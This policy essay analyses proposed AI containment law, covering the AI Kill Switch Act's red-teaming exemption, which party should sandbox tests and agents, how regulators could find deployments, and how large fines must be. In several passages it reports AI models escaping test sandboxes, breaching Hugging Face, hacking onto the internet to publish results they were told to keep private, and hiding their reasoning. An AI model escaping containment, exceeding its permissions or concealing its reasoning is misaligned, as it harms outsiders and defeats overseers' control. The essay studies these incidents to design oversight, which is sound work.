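The EFF's proposal focuses the law on dangerous tests, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act largely excludes them. The bill would allow emergency orders and require companies to report after a "covered incident", which the U.S. House of Representatives draft limits to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario has the same exclusion.

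Some exemption makes sense because testers deliberately provoke models into hiding their abilities or resisting shutdown, and without one every successful test would count as an emergency. Lawmakers also want more testing. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on July 21 to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. More tests of dangerous abilities would mean more chances for a model to escape during a test.

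But the exemption would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. The bill never defines "structured testing", and ExploitGym, with its set tasks and automatic scorer, fits the phrase easily. A prosecutor could argue that the intrusion took place on another company's servers, outside any test, and that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's no longer was. OpenAI could reply more convincingly that a controlled environment is one of the extra conditions that separate red-teaming from other structured testing, which presumably doesn't require one. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* also concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

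The dates help explain the mismatch. The posted draft of the bill is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). On July 23, the sponsors cited the breach as an example of the danger their bill addresses. Congress would have to correct the text, because the Department of Homeland Security's annual revisions cover which companies and systems the law applies to, not what counts as an incident.

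A narrower exemption could protect testers without protecting escapes:

> An operator may turn off a model's refusals for a covered test and does not have to report misconduct that stays inside the test environment. This exemption ends as soon as the system makes an unauthorised connection outside that environment.

OpenAI could still have run its July test without the usual refusals, and its researchers could have watched models cheat and deceive without filing a report each time. But it would have had to report the problem after the unauthorised connections in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

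## Choosing who is bound: developers, deployers, evaluators, cloud hosts or users

The sample clauses impose duties on an "operator". OpenAI was the only operator in its July test, which it ran on its own machines. In the tests Irregular ran for Anthropic, one company supplied the model and the other built the network, so each could have blamed the other under a law that said only "operator".

### Four tests for placing the duty

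In deciding who must sandbox an AI, control over the environment it runs in matters most, because a company cannot disconnect a machine it has no access to. Knowledge of the model's abilities matters too, since whoever chooses the isolation needs to know how capable an agent it must contain.

A third test is the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued for placing losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Suppose one test environment in 50 has an open internet connection, and each such fault causes $100,000 of damage on average. The expected damage is $2,000 per environment. The evaluator that built the environment can check it for $200, while the developer would spend $1,500 because it would first have to study another company's system. Either check costs less than the expected damage,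 but a duty on the evaluator gives the same protection for $1,300 less.

In practice, preventing an accident may take precautions from two parties. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that developers and deployers are probably best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, and that the user may be the better target when someone misuses a system deliberately.

The last test is who can pay for the harm. A company with $1 million in assets loses no more from a $50 million accident than from a $1 million one, so liability gives it too little reason to be careful.

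| Case | Who controls the environment | Who knows the model best | Who can prevent harm most cheaply | Who can pay | Who should have the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer testing its own model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Outside evaluator | Evaluator | Developer | Evaluator for the network, developer for the model's safeguards | Mainly the developer | Both, for different tasks |
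| Firm running an agent on a rented model | The firm, for permissions | Developer | The firm | Depends on its size | The firm, with support from the developer |
| Cloud host | The customer, inside the rented machine | Rarely the host | The customer | Usually the host | The customer, with narrow duties on the host |
| Hobbyist running an open-weight agent at home | Hobbyist | Possibly nobody | Hobbyist, or whoever sets the agent software's defaults | Often nobody | Hobbyist, lightly |

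Where the tests conflict, the party with control should have to contain the AI. Another party's ability to pay is a reason to make that party liable as well, but not a reason to excuse the party with control.

### Developers and outside evaluators

Few people would dispute that developers should contain their own tests, but there is disagreement about how much to ask of smaller developers. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that the largest laboratories can afford audits and legal departments, while developers of open-weight models would struggle to. It also criticizes the leading proposals for not addressing how companies build sandboxes. A narrow containment duty would answer both complaints fairly well, because a company can check that a machine is offline without a compliance department.

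When an outside evaluator runs the tests, control and knowledge are held by different parties. Irregular, which built the environment and left it online by accident, says that customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for checks that are not required. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular traced the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to one issue. A single check by Irregular might have protected all four developers' tests, which is a good reason to put the duty to check on the evaluator.

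But Anthropic decided what Irregular was testing. It supplied models without the cyber safeguards of its public versions, a practice it describes as standard for such tests. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports Anthropic's view that the missing safeguards and monitoring would have blocked what the models did. The law should therefore require the evaluator to isolate the test environment and check that isolation, and forbid the developer to hand over an unprotected model until it has seen the results of the check. The developer should also make sure someone monitors the test.

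In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that evaluators with access to models with reduced or no safeguards be required to maintain security proportionate to the possible consequences. That is a sensible start, but a company could read "security" as only protection against theft, so the law should explicitly mention isolation.

Developers may prefer to leave the whole duty with the evaluator. OpenAI attributes its incident to a misconfigured environment at Irregular, and Meta gives a similar explanation in Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. However, Irregular has about 35 employees and has raised $80 million, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*. It could not pay for a very large accident. The same article quotes an AI executive who counts Irregular among the few organisations able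 to do this work. Unlimited liability for evaluators could therefore leave developers with hardly anyone to test their models.

The proposal by Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues covers a "developer or deployer", and an evaluator is arguably neither. Some evaluators are also public bodies. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Britain's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test of OpenAI's models. Fining a government institute would only move money from one part of government to another, so the law would need another remedy, such as suspending the institute's tests.

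### Firms that run an agent on a rented model

A retailer that deploys an AI sales agent decides which databases the agent can reach, and can easily withhold permission to change prices. The retailer should therefore have the duty to contain the agent, even though the developer knows the model better. The developer should warn its customers about dangerous behaviour it discovers, and be able to cut off access to the model.

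Some deployers would object that they lack the ability to do this. An interviewee in TechTarget similarly argues that companies further down the chain lack the technical means to build the shutdown functions the AI Kill Switch Act requires. These companies cannot shut down the model, but the retailer can still stop its own agent by cancelling the agent's key.

The EU's AI Act divides duties similarly. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The Act classes many systems used in hiring and lending as "high-risk". Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, providers must manage risks and build in logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent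 people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. A deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or modifies it substantially.

That last rule is worth copying because a retailer that rebuilds an agent should not be able to blame the original maker. The rest would contribute less to containment. The sales agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, and Irregular fits neither role well when it tests someone else's unreleased model. The Institute for Law & AI also points out that the Act's definition of "serious incident" was written for systems, and that legislators never adapted it when they added the rules for models. A containment law that adds evaluators or hosts to an existing statute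 would also need to revise that statute's definitions.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed duties for companies that supply agents to consumers. According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), these companies would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, safeguard users' data and keep real-time records of what each agent does. They could not let an agent act against its user's interests, or pass its authority to another company without the user's permission. In return, online platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to give registered agents access on fair terms.

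Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21. Its duties mostly protect the agent's user, so an outsider whose systems an agent damages would benefit only indirectly, for example from the records. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The firm also says compulsory access might give attackers more ways into a platform. The bill's record-keeping duty would be useful in a containment law, but it would not require anyone to sandbox an agent.

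### Cloud hosts and hobbyists

A cloud host can switch off the machine it rents out, but it often doesn't know which model a customer is running or what the customer has asked the model to do. If the law made hosts contain every customer's agent, they would have to inspect a lot of private work. Curl and Rozenshtein see concentrated computing infrastructure as a useful point of control when the law cannot reach the user, who may be anonymous or abroad. They also warn that rules applied so far from the final use are blunt.

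A cloud host should have to provide the isolation it advertises and be able to stop a machine promptly. If it also offers a model as a service, it is running that model, so it should have more of the developer's duties, including being able to cut off access.

Porcaro (2026) goes further in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. He compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite and suggests strict liability, with victims able to recover their full loss from either the hosting provider or the model's user. This would make it more likely that someone could pay. But a host that cannot see what an agent is doing can do little to reduce the risk except turn customers away or charge all of them more.

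A hobbyist might use OpenClaw, an agent that Krebs on Security (2026) describes as designed to take the initiative on its user's behalf. Some users leave it writing and correcting code while they are away from their desks. If the hobbyist connects it to an open-weight model running at home, no developer or cloud host monitors it. The hobbyist controls the computer but may know little about the model and have little money.

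People who run AI agents for personal use could reasonably be required to give them a separate account with limited permissions, but not to undergo audits. The software's publisher could help more easily by restricting permissions by default, although users could change the setting. Some supporters of open software might resist even that, while people worried about catastrophic misuse would consider it far too weak. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the EU's deployer rules cover purely personal use.

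### Size thresholds

Most proposals exempt smaller companies, which spares them paperwork and gives the regulator fewer firms to supervise. Illinois reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The U.S. House draft of the AI Kill Switch Act uses the same figure but counts only revenue from the covered technology. It includes affiliates' revenue, so a company couldn't stay below the threshold by moving sales to a subsidiary. The FRONTIER Act, a broader federal bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, has three tiers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers in the middle tier would need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit.

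| Threshold | Whom it covers | An example it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois' SB 315, heaviest duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A laboratory with billions from investors but few sales |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that offer others a system trained with over $100 million of computing, and earn at least $500 million a year from it | A laboratory that uses its models only internally |
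| Anthropic's framework | Developers using more than 10²⁵ training operations, with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | A small company that adapts an existing model for hacking |
| FRONTIER Act, middle tier | Frontier developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A laboratory that spends heavily but sells nothing |

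Research spending is a better guide than revenue to which developers should be bound, because a company can build and test a dangerous model long before it sells anything. A laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year on research and has no customers could have models as dangerous as any, yet only Anthropic's test in the table would cover it.

The exact figures still matter. In July 2025 Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. A developer with $300 million in revenue and a modest research budget would have been covered by that proposal but is not covered by the 2026 version.

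A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that frontier rules should apply to companies, identified for example by their yearly spending on AI research or computing, rather than to particular models. This would help containment by covering research models that a company never sells, such as the one responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face. But it would not cover Irregular, and neither would any threshold in the table.

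Size thresholds are reasonable for requirements to publish plans and undergo yearly audits. They make less sense for the duty to isolate a hacking test, because the danger to outsiders does not depend on the tester's revenue. Curl and Rozenshtein add that where new firms can easily enter a market, rules that bind only established firms may push the activity towards less scrupulous firms.

### Open-weight models

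Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer cannot see that copy, limit its permissions or switch it off. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access and suspend suspicious accounts. A developer can do this on its own servers, but not on a stranger's computer. The bill would require officials to consider how a company makes its weights available when they update the definitions each year, but it does not specify what an open-weight developer should do. It could, however, cover a cloud company that earned $500 million from serving someone else's open-weight model.

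Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, finds that many technology bills assume one company controls a product's distribution and can govern its later use, which doesn't fit open-source software. In California, open-source developers persuaded lawmakers to correct several such mismatches while keeping the bills' safety aims. A similar correction for containment would drop any duty that requires control over downloaded copies. Legislators could then impose a duty before release, or on whoever runs the model, or impose no special duty at all.

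A duty before release applies at the last point when the developer still controls the model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a strict version, under which a developer would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme before releasing a covered model, even as open source. The tests would need to include copies retrained to remove their refusals, because some downloaders will make such copies. Even then, testers could not anticipate every tool that someone might later attach. It would also be hard to use American law to stop a foreign developer from publishing its weights elsewhere, and several leading open-weight models are Chinese.

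The Trump administration has chosen a lighter approach. Techdirt relays reports that developers may voluntarily submit models for government vetting up to 30 days before release, and that the scheme excludes open models. That exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a mistake in an open release is permanent.

Placing the duty on whoever runs the model is consistent with the test of control. A bank that runs an open-weight agent on its own computers can limit the agent's permissions just as it would with a rented model, and it has more reason to monitor the agent because no developer is doing so. This duty would prevent many accidents by companies that want to obey the law. It would do little to stop criminals, and regulators would have to find the people running these models before they could enforce it.

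The case against a special duty rests on the benefits of open models. Slater reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter crediting open-weight models with more competition, greater user control and better security. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack supports the security claim. But the signatories still asked for targeted measures against real risks. Masnick (2026) is suspicious of such measures when they come from Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models. He argues that Anthropic says it opposes a ban on these models but wants to outlaw what makes them good.

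The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. He is right about deliberate misuse, since a criminal who already has the weights will ignore a containment rule. But a rule could still help prevent accidents, because most people who run agents do not want them to attack strangers. Legislators should therefore put the ordinary containment duty on whoever runs the model, and add a duty before release only for models that show unusually dangerous abilities in tests. For other models, the developer should have no continuing duty to contain other people's copies.

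### Passing the duty on by contract

A company with a legal duty can use contracts to make others do part of the work. A developer could require its evaluator to check every connection before a test, keep the logs and report any fault within a day. According to TechTarget, some companies already ask AI vendors for terms resembling a kill switch. Davis Wright Tremaine advises businesses to cover security, logging, incident notification and liability in their contracts with suppliers of AI agents.

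Contracts work badly when both sides make the same mistake. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew the machines were online, so a promise to use an isolated environment would have changed nothing. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a contract may define a test's targets correctly while the environment is wrong. It asks whether an evaluator that finds a fault months later could tell a customer which of its tests were affected. The evaluator would need to have recorded the configuration of every test.

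Unequal bargaining power also distorts these agreements. A large developer may be able to push nearly all the liability onto a small evaluator, which can pay only what its assets and insurance cover. A shop renting an AI agent usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. Open-weight licences are weaker still, because a developer could require every user to sandbox the model but may never learn who has a copy.

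The injured party is usually outside the contract. In August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that significant questions about legal liability for the incidents remained unanswered. A containment law could prevent some of this confusion by making the duty non-delegable. Anthropic could still pay Irregular to isolate a test and recover its losses if Irregular did the work badly, but Anthropic would remain answerable to the regulator and to anyone the model harmed.

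## Finding the deployments that need containing

The Select Agent Program can list all 230 organisations it has registered to hold dangerous pathogens. Nobody could compile a similar list of AI deployments, because a company can start a new agent in minutes without buying anything unusual or telling anyone. A containment mandate that applies to more than a few famous developers therefore needs a way to find the others.

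### What a regulator cannot see

A model that only its developer's staff use doesn't get the customer complaints, tests by researchers and press coverage that a released model gets, according to Kwon and Casper (2026) in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They describe a circular problem in which a regulator can usually demand documents only from a company that the law covers, but may need those documents to learn whether the law covers the company. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let officials request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would first have to know which developer to ask, and Kwon and Casper think a company could run a powerful internal model for years without receiving a request.

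Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed the day before it admitted the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had told an unreleased model to keep its test results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly on GitHub. A regulator that came across the results would have had no easy way to tell that an escaped model had posted them.

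Open-weight models are harder still to find, since they can run on any suitable private computer. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, searched the internet almost daily for a year for machines running Ollama, a popular program for operating such models. On the last day, in February 2026, they found 16,059. The search could not detect machines that ignore requests from strangers, as computers behind a home router or company firewall normally do, so nobody knows how many more there are.

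Companies often don't know which agents their own staff are running. In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), 21.1% of organisations could not account for unapproved agent activity. The share that could not tell whether employees were using unapproved AI tools of any kind rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6%. The survey covered 750 business leaders, according to IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents*. A Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals produced a much higher figure, with 82% of enterprises running agents they had not known about, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*.

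The two results are compatible, because a firm that has discovered one forgotten agent may still believe it can account for the rest. Software vendors commissioned both surveys, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. In a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees, between one-fifth and one-third used AI outside their IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. That range includes people using ordinary chatbots. Even an honest firm cannot declare an agent it doesn't know about.

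Even an accurate list would soon be out of date. Suppose the retailer registers its sales agent, which can only read figures, and the next day an employee gives the agent a password that lets it change prices. The agent now belongs in a stricter tier, although the model, the machine and the owner have not changed.

Some agents can acquire new abilities without a person's help. OpenClaw, the personal agent that some hobbyists leave running unattended, uses "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools that anyone can publish. The second most downloaded skill lets the agent find and add more skills on its own, according to *VeriGrey* (2026). *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that agents of this kind can rewrite their own code and need their users' passwords for other services. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that OpenClaw's public collection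 of skills nearly doubled in 91 days during the first half of 2026, although growth had slowed by the end of the study.

Public documents fill few of these gaps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers disclose about 30 widely used agents. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, and documentation of sandboxing or similar isolation for only nine agents. Some of the others may well run in sandboxes that their developers never described, but a regulator could not tell which from these documents. The index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally.

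### Declarations and registers

The most direct way to find deployments is to require people to declare them. New York requires large frontier developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. California has no such register. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement there will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but its prediction fits what happened in the summer of 2026, when press reports revealed the Meta and Google cases.

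New York's register identifies companies but, as Kwon and Casper note, not the models they run internally. A more useful entry would describe the deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers state what tasks an internal model performs, how long it works without human steering, what safeguards it has and who may use it. SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both require some reporting on internal use but do not specify these details.

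Companies object that such entries could reveal their research plans to competitors, for instance by showing how much computing power their internal models use. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. This is a reasonable compromise for a large company. A register of everyone who runs an agent would be far more intrusive, because it would give the government a list of the software people use at home.

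Declarations also depend on companies recognising that a rule applies to them. California and New York both require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively". When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). By that standard, a register should use triggers that leave records, such as spending or computing power. Even a clear trigger would not catch a company that lies, or one that doesn't know about its agents because staff never reported them.

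### Cloud hosts' records

A cloud host can check who its customers are, ask what they intend to run, and report unusually large rentals to the government. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips, and any host would notice an order that large.

Running a finished model is harder to detect than training one. A small open-weight model may need only one chip, so its operator looks like any other minor customer. A regulator can learn from a compute report that somebody may be training a frontier model, but will rarely learn from it that an existing model now has dangerous tools. Compute reports also don't cover developers with their own data centres, customers who divide an order among several hosts, or anyone who rents abroad.

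Hosts could learn more by looking inside the machines they rent out, but they would then be reading the files of hospitals, law firms and competitors to find a small number of risky agents. Identity checks alone are less invasive, though they still require hosts to store personal documents that a thief might want. The checks make the most sense for very large rentals, where there are few customers and a mistake about one of them could matter a great deal.

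### Identifiers for agents

An identifier is a label that an agent attaches to its requests so that the website or company receiving them can recognise the agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index to add a cryptographic signature, which a website can check against a published key. Seven published stable names and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

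A signature shows a website which product sent a request but not necessarily which customer was using it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore distinguishes an identifier, which shows that an agent was involved, from a registration that also names the person or company legally answerable for it. A regulator needs the registration to enforce a duty. The proposal would encourage deployers to register by offering them legal protections, though these would be of little use to someone planning to break the law.

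Identifiers would be most useful inside companies. A Cloud Security Alliance survey cited in *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) found that 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish human from agent activity on their systems. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency advises organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and issue them short-lived credentials. The United States has no federal law on agent identity. Several technical registries already compete. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five with different purposes and privacy settings, so an agent listed in one may be missing from the others.

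If every request an agent made carried its owner's name, websites and governments could track that person's agent across the internet. A Chinese proposal in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) would split the information that connects an agent to its owner between two agencies. The state could still compel both agencies to combine their information, but doing so would leave an auditable record. That is better than keeping everything in one file open to the state, provided that someone independent of the state can read the record.

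Labels, like the verified identities in the Stop Rogue AI Act, would not expose an agent that has escaped from a sandbox. Websites could refuse unlabelled agents, but those posing as Chrome browsers would be hard to tell from human visitors.

### Incident reports and insiders

An incident report concerns something that has gone wrong, so investigators waste less time on harmless deployments. Kwon and Casper object that regulators learn about the accident but not about the months of normal operation before it. Reports also depend on somebody noticing the incident, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed.

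A victim may notice an attack without being able to identify its source. Ondrejka (2026) points out in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that Hugging Face could not tell whether its attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. A regulator that received reports from both victims and developers could compare them. In July, OpenAI's staff took a day to connect Hugging Face's announcement with OpenAI's credential alert, but someone holding both might have connected them at once.

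Such reports can contain victims' private data and descriptions of unfixed flaws. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The confidential reports are more useful for finding undeclared deployments, because the summaries leave out the names an investigator would need.

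Employees can warn a regulator before an accident. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays a November 2026 Axios report that cited more than two dozen sources on unreleased models at the two companies. According to the report, some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers. No outside scan could have discovered this. But the sources spoke to journalists, and a regulator would have to obtain test records before it could act on what they said.

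SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and protects employees who report serious dangers or violations. The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who maintains the test network might not qualify, even though she could be the first to notice an open connection, and people working for an evaluator such as Irregular probably would not. New York's law has no equivalent protection. A containment law could easily extend SB 53's protection to anyone who works on a covered test, including contractors.

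Whistleblowing has its own privacy problems, since a tip may expose trade secrets or wrongly accuse a colleague, and an anonymous source is hard to question. It also misses hobbyists who work alone, because they have no colleagues to report them.

### Internet scanning

A scanner sends a short request to public internet addresses and checks whether the reply matches a known program. The owner doesn't have to cooperate, but the results depend heavily on the method, as counts of OpenClaw show. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 exposed copies on January 31, 2026, by searching for web pages with particular titles. On February 12, Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that another firm, SecurityScorecard, had counted more than 135,000.

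The estimates for the end of March are even further apart. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a figure of about 500,000, while *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), a post on the blog CyberDesserts, gives 63,070 copies that Censys had confirmed were running on March 31. The post concludes that exposure had fallen sharply since February. That may be true, but counts made in different ways cannot establish a trend. A regulator using the higher figure would plan for about eight times as many cases as one using the lower.

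Scanners also mainly find systems whose owners were careless. OpenClaw is designed to run on its owner's device, and its control page becomes public only when someone sets it up that way, often by mistake. A scan would miss the retailer's sales agent behind the company firewall, and it would have missed OpenAI's July test. Xu and colleagues' scan of Ollama also left out machines that used newer-style internet addresses (IPv6) or a non-standard port (the numbered channel a program listens on).

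Tracing an owner is difficult even after a successful scan. Over the year, Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 different IP addresses, and 26.4% of them appeared on only one day. By the time a warning letter arrived, another customer might be using the address. The scan also does not distinguish an Ollama machine that runs an agent from one that only answers its owner's questions, with no tools attached.

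Scanning raises a privacy problem because Ollama has no built-in password, so the researchers could list the models on each machine they reached. They published only combined data with identifying details removed. A regulator would want to keep those details, so the law should limit what the regulator may request when scanning and how long it may store the answers.

Xu and colleagues recommend safer default settings and warnings from cloud hosts instead of pursuing individual owners. Ten hosting providers accounted for 46.69% of their observations, weighted by how many days each machine was visible. Each provider could check its own network for the open port and warn the customer, which would reduce the number of exposed machines without telling the government who owned them. This would not help with agents that are dangerous because of what they can reach from behind a firewall.

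### Why most alarms would be false

A regulator might combine these methods into one automatic screen that flags suspicious deployments for investigation. Suppose there are 1,000,000 deployments, of which 1,000 are risky. The screen catches 90% of the risky ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

True alarms: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

False alarms: 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950

Share of flags that are right: 900 ÷ 50,850 ≈ 1.8%

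Harmless deployments outnumber risky ones by 999 to 1, so more than 98 of every 100 flags are wrong, even though the screen sounds accurate. If each flag takes an inspector one day to check and an inspector works 220 days a year, the regulator needs about 231 inspectors, roughly 227 of them to check harmless deployments.

| Who is screened | Risky deployments caught | Harmless ones flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Risky deployments missed |
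|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 90% | 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 100 |
| Everyone | 100% | 5% | 1,000 | 49,950 | 2.0% | 0 |
| Everyone | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 100 |
| 40 large developers | 90% | 5% | 180 | 40 | 82% | 820 |

Catching every risky deployment barely improves the result. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% helps a great deal, but it would take very good information about each deployment, which a regulator lacks. A second screen could re-examine the flagged cases. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 810 true alarms and about 2,500 false ones would remain, so nearly a quarter of the flags would be right. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because both screens would probably flag a harmless agent that makes thousands of connections an hour.

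All of this depends on the guess that one deployment in 1,000 is risky. If the true figure were one in 100, about 15% of the deployments flagged by the original screen would be risky. Nobody has measured the proportion, and the surveys of unapproved agents don't help much, because those may not be the dangerous ones.

### Screening only the largest developers

The last row of the table shows what happens if the regulator screens only 40 large developers, and if together they run 1,000 of the million deployments, 200 of them risky. The same screen now produces 180 true alarms and 40 false ones. Its error rates are the same, but risky deployments are much more common in this group.

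With so few companies, the regulator may not need a statistical screen. It can require each company to supply a complete list of its internal deployments and dangerous tests, and inspect a sample. The companies should be able to produce this list. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, which would be hard to do without knowing what they are.

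However, 820 of the 1,000 risky deployments escape detection, 800 of them because they are never screened. They might include a small firm that has adapted an open-weight model for hacking, a retailer whose agent has too many passwords, or an evaluator running somebody else's model. Developers who knew that the regulator never screened such firms could also move risky work to them.

These numbers probably make the narrow approach look worse than it is, because they count every risky deployment equally. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would all be on any list of 40 large developers, and their models carried out the acknowledged break-ins of 2026. But those companies keep extensive records and attract close press attention, so their accidents are more likely to come to light. A similar escape from a small company's computer might never have been traced to its source.

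The better choice is to start with the large developers and the evaluators that test their models, since a developer can name its evaluators on the same form. The law should also let the regulator add a smaller company when there is specific evidence against it. European officials can already designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Everyone else would still have a duty to contain dangerous agents, but the regulator would usually learn of a breach only from a victim, a cloud host or an employee.

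## Setting civil and criminal penalties

A regulator that relies on victims, cloud hosts and employees for information will miss many breaches, so the fines for those it finds have to be high enough to make up for those it misses. The table shows the highest fines in laws, and one bill, that come close to mandating containment.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
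| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Article 101 of the EU AI Act | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Power to fine began in August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | A bill in Congress |

Only California's attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. AGORA's copy of the law lists the grounds: failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the company's safety framework, and failing to follow that framework. The fines apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report critical incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

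The European Commission can fine a model's provider for intentionally or negligently breaking the AI Act, and for withholding documents or refusing to let officials evaluate the model. The Act as adopted in 2024 delayed this power until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission cannot fine it for the breach itself.

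The figures for the AI Kill Switch Act come from HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*. The daily fine applies to companies that disobey a shutdown order or another emergency instruction.

### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh the gain from breaking a law against the likely punishment. A company that thinks this way will skip a precaution if the saving is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine therefore deters only if

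chance of being caught × fine > saving.

Suppose a developer could save $50 million by skipping the isolation and monitoring that the law requires, mostly because its researchers would finish sooner. If it has a 20% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $250 million to deter the violation, since 0.20 × $250 million = $50 million. With the same chance of being caught, a fine capped at $1 million could deter only violations that save less than $200,000 (0.20 × $1 million).

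| Ceiling | Deters savings below | Enough for the $50 million example? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | $200,000 | No |
| RAISE Act, first violation: $1 million | $200,000 | No |
| RAISE Act, later violation: $3 million | $600,000 | No |
| Article 101, small company: €15 million | €3 million | No |
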